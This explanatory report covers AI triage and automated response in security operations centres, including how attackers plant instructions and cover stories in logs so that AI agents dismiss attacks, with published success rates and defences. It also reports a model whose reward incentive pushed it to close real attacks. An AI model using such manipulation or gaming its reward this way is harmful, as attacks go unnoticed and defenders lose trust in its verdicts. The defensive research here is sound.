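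In one of the cases Microsoft has published, an employee at QNET, a direct-selling company, opened a malicious file that used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more malware. Microsoft reports that its software isolated the computer 128 seconds after the first serious alert. The decision took 102 of those seconds. No further malicious activity followed, and QNET's analysts took over once the attack was contained. The case shows that the system can act quickly and correctly, but suppliers naturally choose successes to publish, and nobody can know how far the attack would have gone without the software.

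SentinelOne, another security company, gives customers more say over when AI acts. Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI* reports the company's 2026 announcement that its AI could investigate an alert, reach a verdict and carry out a response. Customers choose which actions the AI may take alone and which need approval, and they can trace and override its actions. Unlike a SOAR playbook, the system bases its next step on what the investigation has found, which makes it more flexible but harder to predict from the settings alone.

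SentinelOne says its AI runs more than 8,500 investigations of critical alerts a day and examines nearly three times as many alerts as customers' analysts reach by hand. These figures cover the investigations, which had been running since June, not the new automatic responses. The announcement gives no rate of wrongful actions or missed attacks, so a customer can't use it to decide where to set the limits.

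### When automatic blocking goes wrong

Wrongful blocking can affect many organisations at once. iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026) reports that an update led Microsoft's anti-malware software to remove two root certificates from the company DigiCert from Windows computers in May 2026. Root certificates are records that a computer uses to decide which websites and programs to trust. The software labelled these two as a severe threat, and some users thought their computers were infected.

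Microsoft restored the certificates with another update but had not explained the error when iTnews reported it. Security researchers suspected a connection to an earlier theft at DigiCert, after which criminals used some of the company's other certificates to make malware look legitimate. The two root certificates were not involved in that theft.

The same article describes a block that was accurate but still disruptive. From mid-April 2026, Windows updates blocked a driver with a serious security flaw. Several backup programs relied on that driver, so some users could no longer open their backups properly or had trouble restoring files. A company hit by ransomware at that time might have needed those backups urgently.

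Microsoft was right about the flaw, so this would not count as an error in a measure of precision. A similar problem can arise when AI acts to contain a real attack. Isolating a compromised hospital computer could interrupt treatment, yet the action would count as a success in a 99% precision figure. A SOC therefore has to track the harm its responses cause as well as whether the attacks were real.

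Both of these blocks came from updates, and they show why a supplier's mistake can be worse than an analyst's. An analyst who misjudges one alert usually isolates one computer, while a faulty update can affect every customer that installs it. Neither block came from an AI agent's judgement about a single alert, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents block the wrong thing.

### Speed against approval

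The case for speed is that an attack can continue while an alert waits for an analyst. At the supercomputing center, almost three and a half hours passed between the first alert about a night-time attack and an analyst's response. SentinelOne's chief product officer, Chris Corde, argues that people respond more slowly at night and on weekends, but attackers don't slow down. In one of Microsoft's earlier cases, according to trackr.live, the software interrupted an attack on a medical research laboratory at 4 a.m.

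Techzine's *Microsoft lets Defender automatically isolate infected PCs* says the new isolation feature is particularly useful to teams that can't watch every alert continuously. A small company that can't pay for a night shift may have to choose between automatic containment and no containment until morning.

Supporters of human approval can reply that waiting for it is often a small part of the delay. According to 2023 IBM figures cited by Mohsin and colleagues, organisations took an average of 204 days to identify a breach and another 73 to contain it. An AI that isolates computers within two minutes of an alert doesn't help during the months before anyone notices the intruder. Approving an action takes far less than 73 days, so much of the containment time must go on finding everything the intruder has reached. Speed matters most for attacks such as ransomware, which can do most of their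 damage within hours of the first clear alert.

One reason to require a person's approval is that the AI may lack business context. It may correctly detect that an executive's laptop is behaving strangely but lack the information that the executive is about to close a deal. Someone on the business side might know this, but the analyst who approves isolating the laptop may not. trackr.live therefore recommends that business managers help decide which machines the AI may never isolate, and that someone sign the list. The signature also shows who accepted the risk, though legal responsibility is a separate question.

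An approval step can also add little judgement. If an analyst receives dozens of requests a night and sees only the evidence the AI has selected, approving them may become a habit. The phishing trial found no clear sign of this with "malicious" verdicts, but its analysts weren't deciding whether to cut off a colleague's access.

Supporters of speed have a good answer to the fear of disruption. They would make the AI's first action temporary and narrow, a middle option between doing nothing until morning and giving the AI full control. The AI could end the accountant's current login session and block new forwarding rules, then let a person decide whether to lock her account. If the AI is wrong, she has to log in again.

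But an action is reversible only if someone is there to reverse it. Automatic containment is attractive at night because the SOC is empty, which also means that an employee whose computer is wrongly isolated may find nobody to call. Even a quick reversal can't bring back an order that has expired. Automatic release limits this harm, but a machine that reconnects before anyone has examined it may let the intruder continue. A company that lets AI contain attacks at night therefore still needs a person on call, although that person can check what the AI did instead of rushing to stop the attack.

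The case for letting AI act alone is stronger for workstations and ordinary accounts when the evidence is good, nobody is on duty and the action is easy to undo. Human approval makes more sense for servers that many people depend on, for actions that are hard to reverse, and for any system whose error rate the SOC hasn't measured. Most organisations are more cautious, since only 14% of the professionals in Darktrace's survey said that AI could take remedial action alone in their SOC.

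Suppose that locking the accountant out overnight by mistake would cost $200, and that locking out a thief would save $20,000 by morning. The threshold for locking the account is again about 1%. A login from Brazil probably doesn't reach it, because most such alerts are harmless. If the account then starts forwarding invoices to an outside address, the chance of an attack might rise to 30%. The AI should then lock the account at once, even though the accountant probably set up the forwarding herself.

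Closing the alert requires much stronger evidence. Suppose her calendar shows a holiday in Rio, and the AI estimates the chance of an attack at one in 1,000. If a missed attack could eventually cost $300,000, closing the alert without review carries an expected loss of $300, ten times the cost of an analyst's review.

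## Can attackers or bad feedback mislead automated triage?

Attackers can mislead automated triage because they write part of the evidence it reads. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated an attacker who revised a cover story after each failure. The attacker got Google's Gemini 4 to close four of 24 attacks that the model would otherwise have kept open. Bad feedback misleads triage more slowly, as SOCs add exceptions to silence false alarms and rarely remove them.

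### Evidence that the attacker writes

An intruder chooses file names, email text, web addresses and the usernames to try, and the SOC's systems record them all. An AI that reads those records therefore reads the attacker's words along with the facts about the attack. A model that finds tumours in X-rays doesn't have this problem, because no one designs a tumour to avoid detection.

*Prompt injection* hides an instruction in the data, such as an order to mark the alert harmless. It can work because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. A cover story instead offers an innocent explanation, such as a claim that the activity is approved maintenance, and might fool a human analyst too.

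Even evidence that looks independent may come from the attacker. Someone who has stolen the accountant's email password may also be able to add a holiday in Rio to her calendar, so the calendar may not be a reliable way to check whether she was in Brazil. A confirmation on her phone or an entry in the company's leave records would be harder to fake.

Attackers have already tried to influence AI tools this way. A Black Hat conference talk cites a 2025 report by the security company Check Point about malware containing text addressed to AI analysers. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) tested AI that detects phishing websites and found that even leading models were vulnerable to planted text that human visitors would not notice.

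### How well do models resist?

Few studies have tested SOC agents against manipulated evidence, and the main ones with published success rates used benchmarks or simulations, not working SOCs.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on invented log entries. They planted text in 120 entries about attacks and asked the model to classify each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. The table shows how often the planted text led the model to call the attack harmless, hide it or play it down in a summary, or advise against acting.

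| Planted text and task | No defence | Fields marked as data | Marked, with keyword filter | Marked, with fixed choice of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to ignore instructions, classification | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| False claim of authority, classification | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Fake end of log and verdict, classification | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Fake end of log and verdict, summary | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
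| False claim of authority, recommendation | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |

Telling the model to ignore its instructions, the best-known attack, never worked on classification. Adding defences did not always help, as false claims of authority succeeded more often when the model was limited to a fixed set of answers than when the fields were only marked. Summaries were the most vulnerable. This matters to a SOC that lets AI write reports but not close alerts, because an analyst may close an alert after reading a misleading summary.

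Karanjai, Lu and colleagues report much higher success rates in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (2026). They tested three commercial models on 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 contained planted text. The attacks aimed to hide activity, raise false alarms, leak information or take over the model's output, and 83.4% succeeded when the models had no special protection. Combining input filters, stricter instructions and checks on the output reduced the success rate to 8.4%. An attacker can also get past filters that examine one entry at a time by splitting an instruction across several entries. This technique succeeded 76.4% of the time.

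Canale tested newer models against a more persistent attacker in a simulation of a large technology company's systems, and instructed the models to treat every field as untrusted data. Fixed instructions planted in the logs caused one wrong closure by Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a smaller Google model, and none by Gemini 4.

The adaptive attacker was another AI model, which wrote text for a field that a real intruder could control, received the verdict and tried again. Flash-lite closed 19 of 46 attacks before any manipulation. The attacker got it to close 22% of the other 27 at the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed four of 28 attacks before any manipulation and another four after one attempt, but none of the remaining 20 within four attempts. The successful texts were cover stories, such as claims that a team had authorised the work.

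The attacker had the advantage of seeing the SOC's verdict, which a real intruder seldom sees. But an intruder who can get the same product could practice on it first. Failed attempts are also risky, because the model labeled the activity malicious in more than 80% of all attempts.

Wilson's *The Weight of Evidence* describes work at Microsoft that altered one piece of a triage agent's evidence at a time. Changing a single field could change the verdict while the agent's reasoning still looked sound. Wilson recommends monitoring for wrong closures first. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC* describes a study at Salesforce of which attacker-written fields pass through a working SIEM to the agents behind it. Neither conference abstract gives success rates.

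### Exceptions that nobody removes

Triage can develop blind spots without an attacker's help. When a detection rule raises too many false alarms, an analyst adds an exception, for instance for a backup program that behaves like malware. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) tracked such exceptions in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many security products use. They used a program to search 8,234 revisions over nine years for changes that made a rule ignore more activity without widening what it detects.

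Maintainers added exceptions in 1,642 revisions and removed them in 304, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exceptions changed, 86% ended up with more than they started with. The researchers estimate that 86.7% of exceptions remain in force after three years. Net additions per rule rose from less than 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026.

One rule flags programs that load a Windows component used for backup copies, because ransomware often loads it just before encrypting files. In October 2022, the rule's maintainers excluded every program in Windows' standard program folders. According to a comment in the rule, users should replace this exception with the specific programs they run, but the exception was still there three and a half years later.

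Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that people review a rule when it goes off, so an exception removes the signal that would prompt a review. This explanation fits the data, but they did not test it. They also found that exceptions on rules that were the only ones covering an attack technique lasted about as long as other exceptions. Only 71 exceptions were on such rules, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

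Many exceptions are easy to exploit. Of 5,336 exceptions based on a file's name or location, 64.1% would cover an intruder's program if it had a suitable name, even if the intruder had no administrator rights. The study did not look for attackers who had done this, and it covers a shared collection rather than any organisation's own SOC. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 48 of the 58 changes that could be judged were real exceptions. But the study's detection program overlooks some exceptions, such as a broad one that replaces several narrow ones, so the true ratio may be higher than 5.4 to 1.

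### When AI learns from closures

An AI that learns from closed alerts can acquire exceptions that nobody wrote. Suppose the accountant visits Brazil four times and analysts correctly close each alert. The AI learns that her Brazilian logins are harmless and closes the fifth alert, which a thief triggered. Someone can find and delete an exception written as a line in a rule, but in a trained model the same exception may be spread across thousands of numbers.

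The problem gets worse if the AI also learns from its own closures, because each wrong closure then counts as evidence that the next similar alert is harmless. Sophos avoids part of this loop by leaving out alerts that an earlier version of its classifier closed. Elastic's agents read only the past 30 days of closed cases, so a mistake drops out after a month unless someone repeats it.

An attacker could also poison the feedback by setting off harmless alerts until analysts routinely close them, then hiding a real attack among similar alerts. The tests of planted text don't show how well this would work, because they changed the evidence and not the feedback.

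Even feedback based on correct answers can teach the wrong lesson. Canale trained a small language model on labelled alerts, then trained it further by rewarding its verdicts. For a harmless alert, the model gained 1 point for closing it and nothing for sending it to review. For a real attack, it lost 1 point for closing the alert and gained 0.5 for sending it to review. If *p* is the probability of an attack, closing earns 1 − 2*p* points on average and review earns 0.5*p*, so closing pays when

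1 − 2p > 0.5p, or p < 0.4

A model that followed this incentive would close an alert that had a 39% chance of being an attack. In the earlier cost example, closing an alert without review made sense only when that chance was below 1 in 10,000.

Before it was trained with rewards, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about types of attack absent from its training. Afterward, it closed 43% to 86% of them across six training runs. Canale suspects that the incentive caused the increase but could not confirm it. Making the penalty for closing an attack five times larger reduced these wrong closures from 57% to 43% in one run, but in another they rose from 68% to 70%.

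### The same miss in many organisations

When many organisations share a rule or a model, they can share its mistakes. Every organisation that uses SigmaHQ's rules unchanged inherits their exceptions, including exceptions for software it has never installed. Rules that organisations choose for themselves vary much more. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite a study of 130,000 network detection rules that found almost no overlap between organisations' sets.

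Suppose ten companies face the same attack, and each has a 10% chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If they all use one model that makes the same mistakes at every company, the chance is one in ten. On average one company misses the attack in both cases, but with independent mistakes at least one company will almost certainly notice it and can warn the rest.

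Real SOCs fall somewhere between these extremes. Human teams read the same threat reports and buy the same tools, so their mistakes overlap too. Companies using the same model may also give it different instructions and data. ALERT-BENCH, the test in which five agent designs used the same model, offers a rough indication of the overlap. All five missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts, compared with about nine expected from their measured miss rates if their mistakes had been independent. Some of those alerts may have been hard for any system. The result doesn't show how much misses overlap between companies, and nobody appears to have measured that in working SOCs.

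### Defences and their limits

Separating data from instructions is the most direct defence against prompt injection. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) recommends keeping the fields that a cloud provider generates apart from those that outsiders can write, and limiting the length of the latter. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, studied agents that manage IT systems and found that cleaning the system data reliably blocked their attacks without harming the agents' normal work. That defence relies on such data containing little user-written text. An agent that checks emails for phishing can't discard their text, because it needs the text to judge them.

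Separating instructions from data also does little against a cover story, because the cover story is itself data. A SOC could instead require every closure to rest on at least one fact the attacker could not have written. Pandey and Bhujang suggest making the model cite the fields that support a harmless verdict, and ordinary software could then check who controls those fields. If an entry mentions an approved maintenance ticket, the agent should look up the ticket.

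Commercial filters offer weak protection against malicious text in logs. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) placed 32 malicious texts in realistic cloud logs. Microsoft's filter caught one and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same texts outside the logs.

Minimal permissions limit the damage when an attack gets through. Shah also tested eight models as debugging agents that could run commands. The share of trials in which they tried to run the planted command ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. Instructing the models to investigate and do nothing else reduced that share to under 2% for every model except Llama, which still tried to run the command in 30% of trials. An agent without the ability to run commands can't run a planted one. *AutoDojo* (2026), which tests defences against attackers who adapt, also found that some restrictions built into the surrounding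 system still offered protection.

A triage agent that can only close alerts can still do serious harm, so its permission to close them needs limits too. Canale's full system sends the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and lets Gemini 4 close others only when it is at least 90% confident. In the first three simulated periods, the system detected 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts regardless of the model's decisions. The model hid none of the other 25, but it hid four attacks in three later periods. The adaptive attacker tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two cases, but each of those attacks had set off another alert that the attacker could not alter. These limits can't help with attacks that the detection rules miss. The full system found 88% of attacks of the types its rules had been tuned for, but only 17% of attacks of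 other types.

Reviewing feedback before the AI learns from it can keep the AI from repeating a mistake. The SOC could record the reason for each closure, so that the AI learns that the accountant was in Brazil until Friday, not that Brazil is always safe for her. It could also exclude the AI's own closures from the feedback and have a second analyst check a sample of the rest, but attacks are so rare that a small sample will probably contain none of the wrong closures.

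Dhananjeyan and Kumaran propose expiry dates for exceptions, so that someone has to decide whether to keep each one. They would first review the 12.3% of file-based exceptions that are both broad and easy for an intruder to use. They did not test whether expiry dates work. When an exception expires, the false alarms it suppressed return, and a busy analyst may renew the exception without reviewing it.

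A second detector helps most if it uses different evidence. Another language model given the same log entry may be misled by the same cover story, but a program that measures how much data leaves a computer doesn't use that entry. A second detector can also add false alarms. If two detectors each flag a different 1% of harmless alerts, and the SOC escalates whatever either one flags, analysts in the imaginary SOC with 10,000 alerts a day would get about 200 false alarms a day instead of 100.

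The second detector can also be wrong or compromised. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) describes a test in which several detectors give an AI investigator the same false answer. The investigator can repeat that answer or pass the case to a person, and the test measures how often it repeats the answer.

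## What tests would justify giving AI more authority?

A SOC has good grounds to let AI close one type of alert if the AI has caught nearly all of several hundred varied attacks of that type, and if audits of its live closures then find no missed attacks. Audits alone aren't enough, because attacks are so rare that a system that closed every alert would usually pass an audit of 3,000 closures. To test the AI properly, someone has to replay or plant attacks.

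### A staged path for one alert type

An AI can be good at one type of alert and poor at another, so it makes sense to extend its authority one alert type at a time. For example, suppose the unusual-country rule that flagged the accountant's login produces 200 of the imaginary SOC's 10,000 daily alerts, and the AI would close 160 of them. The thresholds in the table are illustrative, and a real SOC would set its own according to how much damage a missed attack could do.

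| Stage | What the SOC measures | Condition for advancing | Condition for stepping back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay of past cases | Recall on known attacks; share of harmless alerts closed | The AI catches all of 300 varied attacks and closes enough harmless alerts to save work | It misses an attack, so engineers fix the cause and test it on new cases |
| 2. Parallel running | Recall on attacks planted among live alerts; reasons for disagreements with analysts | In 90 days, the AI misses no real attack that analysts found, and at most one planted attack a month | It misses more, and returns to stage 1 |
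| 3. Recommendations with approval | Share of planted attacks that analysts catch when they can see the AI's verdict | Analysts catch at least as many as they did without it | They catch fewer, so the SOC hides the verdict until they have given their own |
| 4. Automatic closing with audits | Missed attacks in a random sample of closures; recall on planted attacks | 3,000 audited closures contain no missed attack, and the AI misses at most one planted attack a month | Auditors find a missed attack, or the AI misses two planted ones in a month, and people review every alert of this type again |
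| 5. Wider authority | The same measures for each new alert type, plus the harm done by any containment | Each new type or action has passed the earlier stages | A missed attack, a harmful action or a major change to the system |

Other sources recommend a similar order. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026) recommends an offline review on synthetic data, then a pilot in which the AI can read a limited set of live logs but cannot take any response actions. Swimlane's *How AI Can Deliver Clear and Defensible SOC Verdicts* recommends a parallel run in which the agent and the analyst judge each alert independently. Swimlane, which sells security automation, compared its agents with about 35,000 human investigations before relying on the agents to work alone.

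Parallel running is a good way to find practical problems, such as searches that fail or local facts that the AI lacks. The SOC will learn little about recall, though, unless it plants attacks. Aaron Bugal, a security chief at Sophos, told PCQuest that the first 90 to 180 days are especially important for reviewing an autonomous system's decisions. But the supercomputing center had three successful attacks in 578 days, so a 180-day review there would include less than one on average.

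Analysts who see an AI verdict of "harmless" tend to accept it, so a high approval rate at stage 3 is not evidence that the AI is ready for stage 4.

### How many closures must an audit cover?

Suppose auditors examine *n* randomly chosen closures and find no missed attack. If a share *p* of all closures were missed attacks, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible:

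(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the SOC reviews 3,000 closures and finds no missed attacks, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 closures is a missed attack. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the break-even point for closing without review in the earlier cost example, takes about 30,000 closures with no missed attacks. The table converts these samples into analyst time, at 10 minutes per closure and 1,320 hours per analyst per year. Its last column covers a useless system that closes every alert, in a SOC where 1 alert in 10,000 comes from a real attack.

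| Closures audited, with no missed attack | Miss rate among closures is below | Analyst hours | Years of one analyst's work | Chance that the useless system passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 50 | 0.04 | 97% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 0.4 | 74% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 3.8 | 5% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 379 | almost 0% |

Auditors would need the sample in the last row to show that a system in this SOC finds 99% of attacks, because such a system wrongly closes only about one real attack per million closures. They would have to read every closure for about ten months. Even the 3,000-closure audit would take more than six months for the unusual-country rule if auditors checked one closure in ten.

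These figures also assume that auditors recognise every missed attack they see. If they recognised only half, they would need to check twice as many closures. If they found one missed attack among 3,000 closures, the upper limit would rise to about 1 in 630.

Audits work much better where attacks are common. In the earlier phishing example, an agent with 80% recall closed 880 emails, 24 of which were malicious. A random sample of about 110 closed emails would have a 95% chance of including at least one malicious email.

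Several companies have published their audit procedures. *Will AI replace SOC analysts?* (Soldatov, 2024), for example, describes a conventional machine-learning system that handles about 30% of alerts in Kaspersky's monitoring service. Analysts recheck about 10% of its verdicts, and the company retrains it if errors exceed a threshold such as 2%. That threshold could still allow many missed attacks. The service had 431,512 alerts in 2023, and 7.5% of them were linked to real incidents. If the system closed 30% of the alerts and 2% of those closures were wrong, it would dismiss about 2,600 incident-related alerts a year, or 8% of all such alerts. Kaspersky limits this risk by excluding its most critical detection rules from the system.

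Intezer, which sells an AI-run SOC, has its analysts review a random 5% of alerts. *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* (Tevet, 2025) reports that this gives a margin of error below 2% with 95% confidence. This is precise enough to measure overall accuracy, but 2% is 200 times the share of real attacks in the imaginary SOC.

Other companies borrow from manufacturing, where inspectors check a few items and reject the whole batch if too many are defective. *How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) describes how the security company Expel applied the standard ISO 2859-1 to its human analysts. Expel inspected 20 of about 500 daily alerts and allowed up to four defects. Under that rule, a team that mishandled one alert in ten would pass on 96% of days. The rule may suit procedural slips, but it is far too lenient for missed attacks. Dropzone AI has drawn on the same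 standard to check its AI's verdicts.

Wirespeed, which monitors alerts for clients, is much stricter. If a sample contains even one alert that the company should have escalated but didn't, the whole batch fails and people review every detection in it. Expel now closes some identity alerts automatically, and *How we built this* (Chen, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2025) describes two safeguards. Analysts receive a random subset of the closures, and certain high-impact alerts always go to a person.

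Published accounts describe audit procedures much more often than results. Sophos has published an estimated error rate, but the accounts of audits at Kaspersky, Intezer and Expel omit the number of missed attacks found. Stellar Cyber's AI closed 8,047 alerts in its customer trials, according to Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026). Even if independent reviewers had checked every one and found no missed attacks, that would only have shown that the miss rate was below about 1 in 2,700.

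### Tests that contain attacks

A test made up of attacks needs far fewer cases. By the same formula, if an AI catches all 300 attacks in a test, its recall is above 99% with 95% confidence. An AI with a recall of exactly 99% would pass this test only one time in 20. A SOC could instead reach the same conclusion with about 470 attacks and at most one miss.

The attacks also have to differ from each other. Three hundred near-copies of one web scan amount to little more than one test, which was a weakness of ALERT-BENCH.

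Replaying past incidents is one way to get varied test cases. *SIR-Bench*, a paper by Amazon researchers, took 129 patterns from past investigations, rebuilt similar cloud systems and carried out the attacks again from a separate account, so the logs were genuine. A language model then varied details such as names, regions and techniques to produce 794 cases. Security engineers reviewed the variations and rejected about 15% as unrealistic or lacking evidence. Because the cases come from only 129 patterns, they provide less independent evidence than 794 unrelated cases would.

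A SOC can also plant attacks in its own systems. A tester could sign in to an ordinary-looking mailbox through a Brazilian IP address and create a rule that forwards invoices. Unlike a public benchmark, this tests the AI with the SOC's own detection rules, logs and background noise. Kersten and colleagues used planted attacks to study analysts, and the same method works for AI. The test accounts must look like any others, or the AI may learn to recognise the tests. If each attack took two hours to prepare, 300 would take 600 hours, about as long as auditing 3,600 closures.

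In a red-team exercise, security testers try to break in as a real intruder would, usually without warning the defenders. They can change tactics when something fails, for example by inventing a better cover story for the AI to read. Such exercises are too few to measure recall, but unlike tests of triage, they can reveal attacks that never trigger an alert.

SOCs should report results separately for each type of alert. The *SIR-Bench* agent caught 99% of password-guessing attacks and 94% of attacks involving badly configured systems. It wrongly escalated 17% of harmless configuration alerts but 52% of harmless alerts about malicious files, probably because the cloud logs didn't record activity inside individual machines. One overall score would not show how little work the agent saves on malicious-file alerts.

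The test cases should also come from a later period than the examples used to train or instruct the AI. Chen, Long and Wang (2026) ran this kind of test in *REFINE*, with alerts from a large company's SOC. Their system, also called REFINE, uses 100 past alerts of one type to write instructions for an AI agent. It accepts instructions only if the agent misses none of the threats among those alerts when following them. If it can't find such instructions, it leaves the work to people. The researchers then tested the agent on 150 later alerts of each type.

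| Alert type | Threats among the later alerts | Recall on earlier alerts | Recall on later alerts | Lowest recall still plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 66 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Suspicious programs on a computer | 60 | 100% | 81% | about 70% |
| Theft of Windows password data | 19 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 100% | 100% | 55% |

The last column is a rough calculation with 95% confidence. A test on the earlier alerts alone would have suggested that the agent was ready to close all four types, but on the later alerts it missed about a fifth of the threats from suspicious programs. Even with its perfect score on five threats, the agent could have a true miss rate of almost half.

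For password theft, the agent missed nothing, but the share of harmless alerts it closed fell from about 90% to 47%. That left people with more alerts to read, which is much safer than missing an attack.

### Who decides the right answer?

How reliable a test is depends on the accuracy of the answers used to score it. The REFINE study treated the analysts' everyday verdicts as the correct answers, and Chen and colleagues say those verdicts reflect the company's priorities and appetite for risk. If the analysts and the agent both dismissed an attack, the study would count that as a correct closure, and so would Swimlane's comparison.

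Careful experts also disagree. Five engineers with three to eight years of experience labelled the *SIR-Bench* cases. A second engineer reviewed each label, and the two agreed on 94.2% of verdicts. At that rate, two reviewers would disagree about roughly 170 closures in an audit of 3,000. The SOC would have to settle all of them before claiming a miss rate below 1 in 1,000.

Reviewers also need to reach their own verdict before they see the AI's. Banstola and colleagues suggest hiring independent analysts to redo some of the tickets from their field study. In an audit, two people could judge each alert separately, and a third could settle disagreements. The sample should include some escalated alerts, so reviewers can't assume the AI closed everything they see.

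The SOC can test its reviewers too, by hiding a few known attacks in the audit sample. If they recognise only eight out of ten, they have probably also overlooked some of the AI's misses. Rechecking old closures after a few months also helps, because some attacks are discovered only when a customer, a bank or the police report them. Soldatov recommends checking analysts' past verdicts before training an AI on them, and Kaspersky samples its analysts' current verdicts as well as the AI's.

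An AI doesn't have to be perfect to deserve more authority. *SIR-Bench* estimates from operational data that tier 2 analysts under time pressure catch 85–90% of real attacks. For a team in that range, an AI that catches 95% would be an improvement. To compare the two, the SOC has to give its analysts and the AI the same planted attacks.

### Can AI judge the quality of investigation reports?

Some companies propose using AI to review all of a SOC's work instead of a small sample. PwC says that SOCs usually check about 10% of closed tickets, and it has built an agent to assess every closed ticket against the client's procedures. Expel's *How does SOC quality management balance speed and accuracy?* also recommends using AI to check all work against a list of quality criteria.

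Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, tested how well language models can do this. The researchers, who work for Panasonic, studied 13 public guidelines and interviewed 15 practitioners about what makes a good report. They arrived at 11 criteria in three groups:

- **Helping the reader decide:** a clear conclusion, specific and prioritised next steps, the effect on the business, and language that suits the reader.
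- **Explaining the event:** accurate facts with stated assumptions, knowledge of the local setting, technical depth, and comparisons with past behaviour or other logs.
- **Making the work checkable:** a clear structure, a traceable link from evidence to conclusion, and clear limits on what the analyst examined and is responsible for.

Their system, MESSALA, turns these criteria into a checklist. For each question, a language model gives a quick score from 1 to 5. It then breaks the question into points to check in that report, scores it again and reconciles the two scores. For instance, if a report attributes odd traffic to maintenance, the model checks whether the times match.

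Okada and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 755 checklist items from 50 reports, 40 from real SOCs and 10 written by a language model. With GPT-4.1 mini, MESSALA's correlation with the human ratings was 0.66, where 1 would be perfect, and its typical error was 0.89 points. A simple prompt achieved a correlation of 0.65, but its typical error was 1.24 points because it tended to score reports too generously. With Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, MESSALA's correlation was only 0.38. People also disagree on these questions. When two experienced reviewers tried a draft of the checklist, they agreed on whether a report met an item for just over 60% of the items.

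The researchers also planted defects in 44 reports, such as missing reasons for a conclusion or a lack of local context. MESSALA's comments fully or partly identified 38 of the defects, compared with 31 for the simple prompt. Checking ten items in a typical report cost about four cents and took just over three minutes. Three practitioners found MESSALA's comments more useful than the simple prompt's but slightly less accurate, partly because they focused too much on minor issues.

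This is promising for improving reports, but it provides little evidence about missed attacks. All 40 real reports concluded that the alert was harmless, and the researchers were looking for poor explanations rather than wrong verdicts. A report on the accountant's login could meet all 11 criteria and still be wrong if the agent never searched for forwarding rules. An AI reviewer that reads only the report could not discover those rules.

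AI graders can do better with a more specific task. *SecRespond* (2026), a test of agents that respond to break-ins, uses three language models to grade the agents against a set of scoring rules. A security expert graded a sample covering 60 checkpoints without seeing the models' scores, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.96. Judging whether an agent completed a defined step is probably easier than judging whether a report is persuasive. But the *SIR-Bench* researchers stopped using a language model to match an agent's findings to the correct ones because people often disagreed with its decisions. They replaced it with a simple measure of overlapping text, which matched people's decisions 91.3% of the time.

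An AI reviewer could therefore check every ticket for skipped steps and weak reasoning, and send the worst ones to human auditors. The SOC would still need the auditors to check a random sample of tickets, because a persuasive report that missed an attack would not be among the worst.

### When to test again

Approval should lapse when something important changes. The table suggests a test for each kind of change.

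| Change | Example | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model or instructions | A supplier updates its language model | Repeat the full replay before the switch, then run the new version in parallel |
| New or altered log source | The company changes its login provider | Plant attacks for every alert type that relies on those logs |
| New attack technique | Thieves steal active login sessions instead of passwords | Add examples to the replay set and test them within days |
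| Change in the organisation | The company opens an office in São Paulo | Audit extra closures of the affected alert types |
| Unexplained change in results | The share of alerts closed jumps from 80% to 95% | Return the alerts to people until someone finds the cause |

A different model can be better at one type of alert and worse at another. Chen and colleagues ran two models without REFINE's instructions on the same earlier alerts. Recall on suspicious programs was 81% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 90% with Kimi-K2.6, but on password theft it was 92% with DeepSeek and 71% with Kimi. The password-theft set contained only eight threats, which each model judged three times, so the exact gap is uncertain. A SOC that switched to Kimi after testing only suspicious programs would have seen the improvement and missed the decline on password theft. Customers who use a hosted model should also ask the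 supplier to announce updates in advance so they know when to retest.

Changes in logs can cause an AI to block too much or to close too many alerts. Splunk's *When Should You Trust AI For Mission-Critical Tasks in the SOC?* describes an AI that blocks every login after a company switches login providers, because it mistakes the new pattern for an attack. Everyone would notice that within minutes. If a log source stops working, the AI's searches may come back empty and lead it to close more alerts without anyone noticing. In PCQuest, Bugal advises checking that systems keep recording useful logs under heavy load and other abnormal conditions.

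REFINE is designed to rewrite the agent's instructions when a sample of closed alerts contains any missed threat or when accuracy falls by a statistically significant amount. It then starts afresh from the latest alerts, because old verdicts can become wrong. For example, an internet address that analysts once escalated may be harmless after the company's firewall blocks it. Starting afresh makes sense for instructions, but discarding old attacks from the test set would be risky, because an intruder can return to an old technique.

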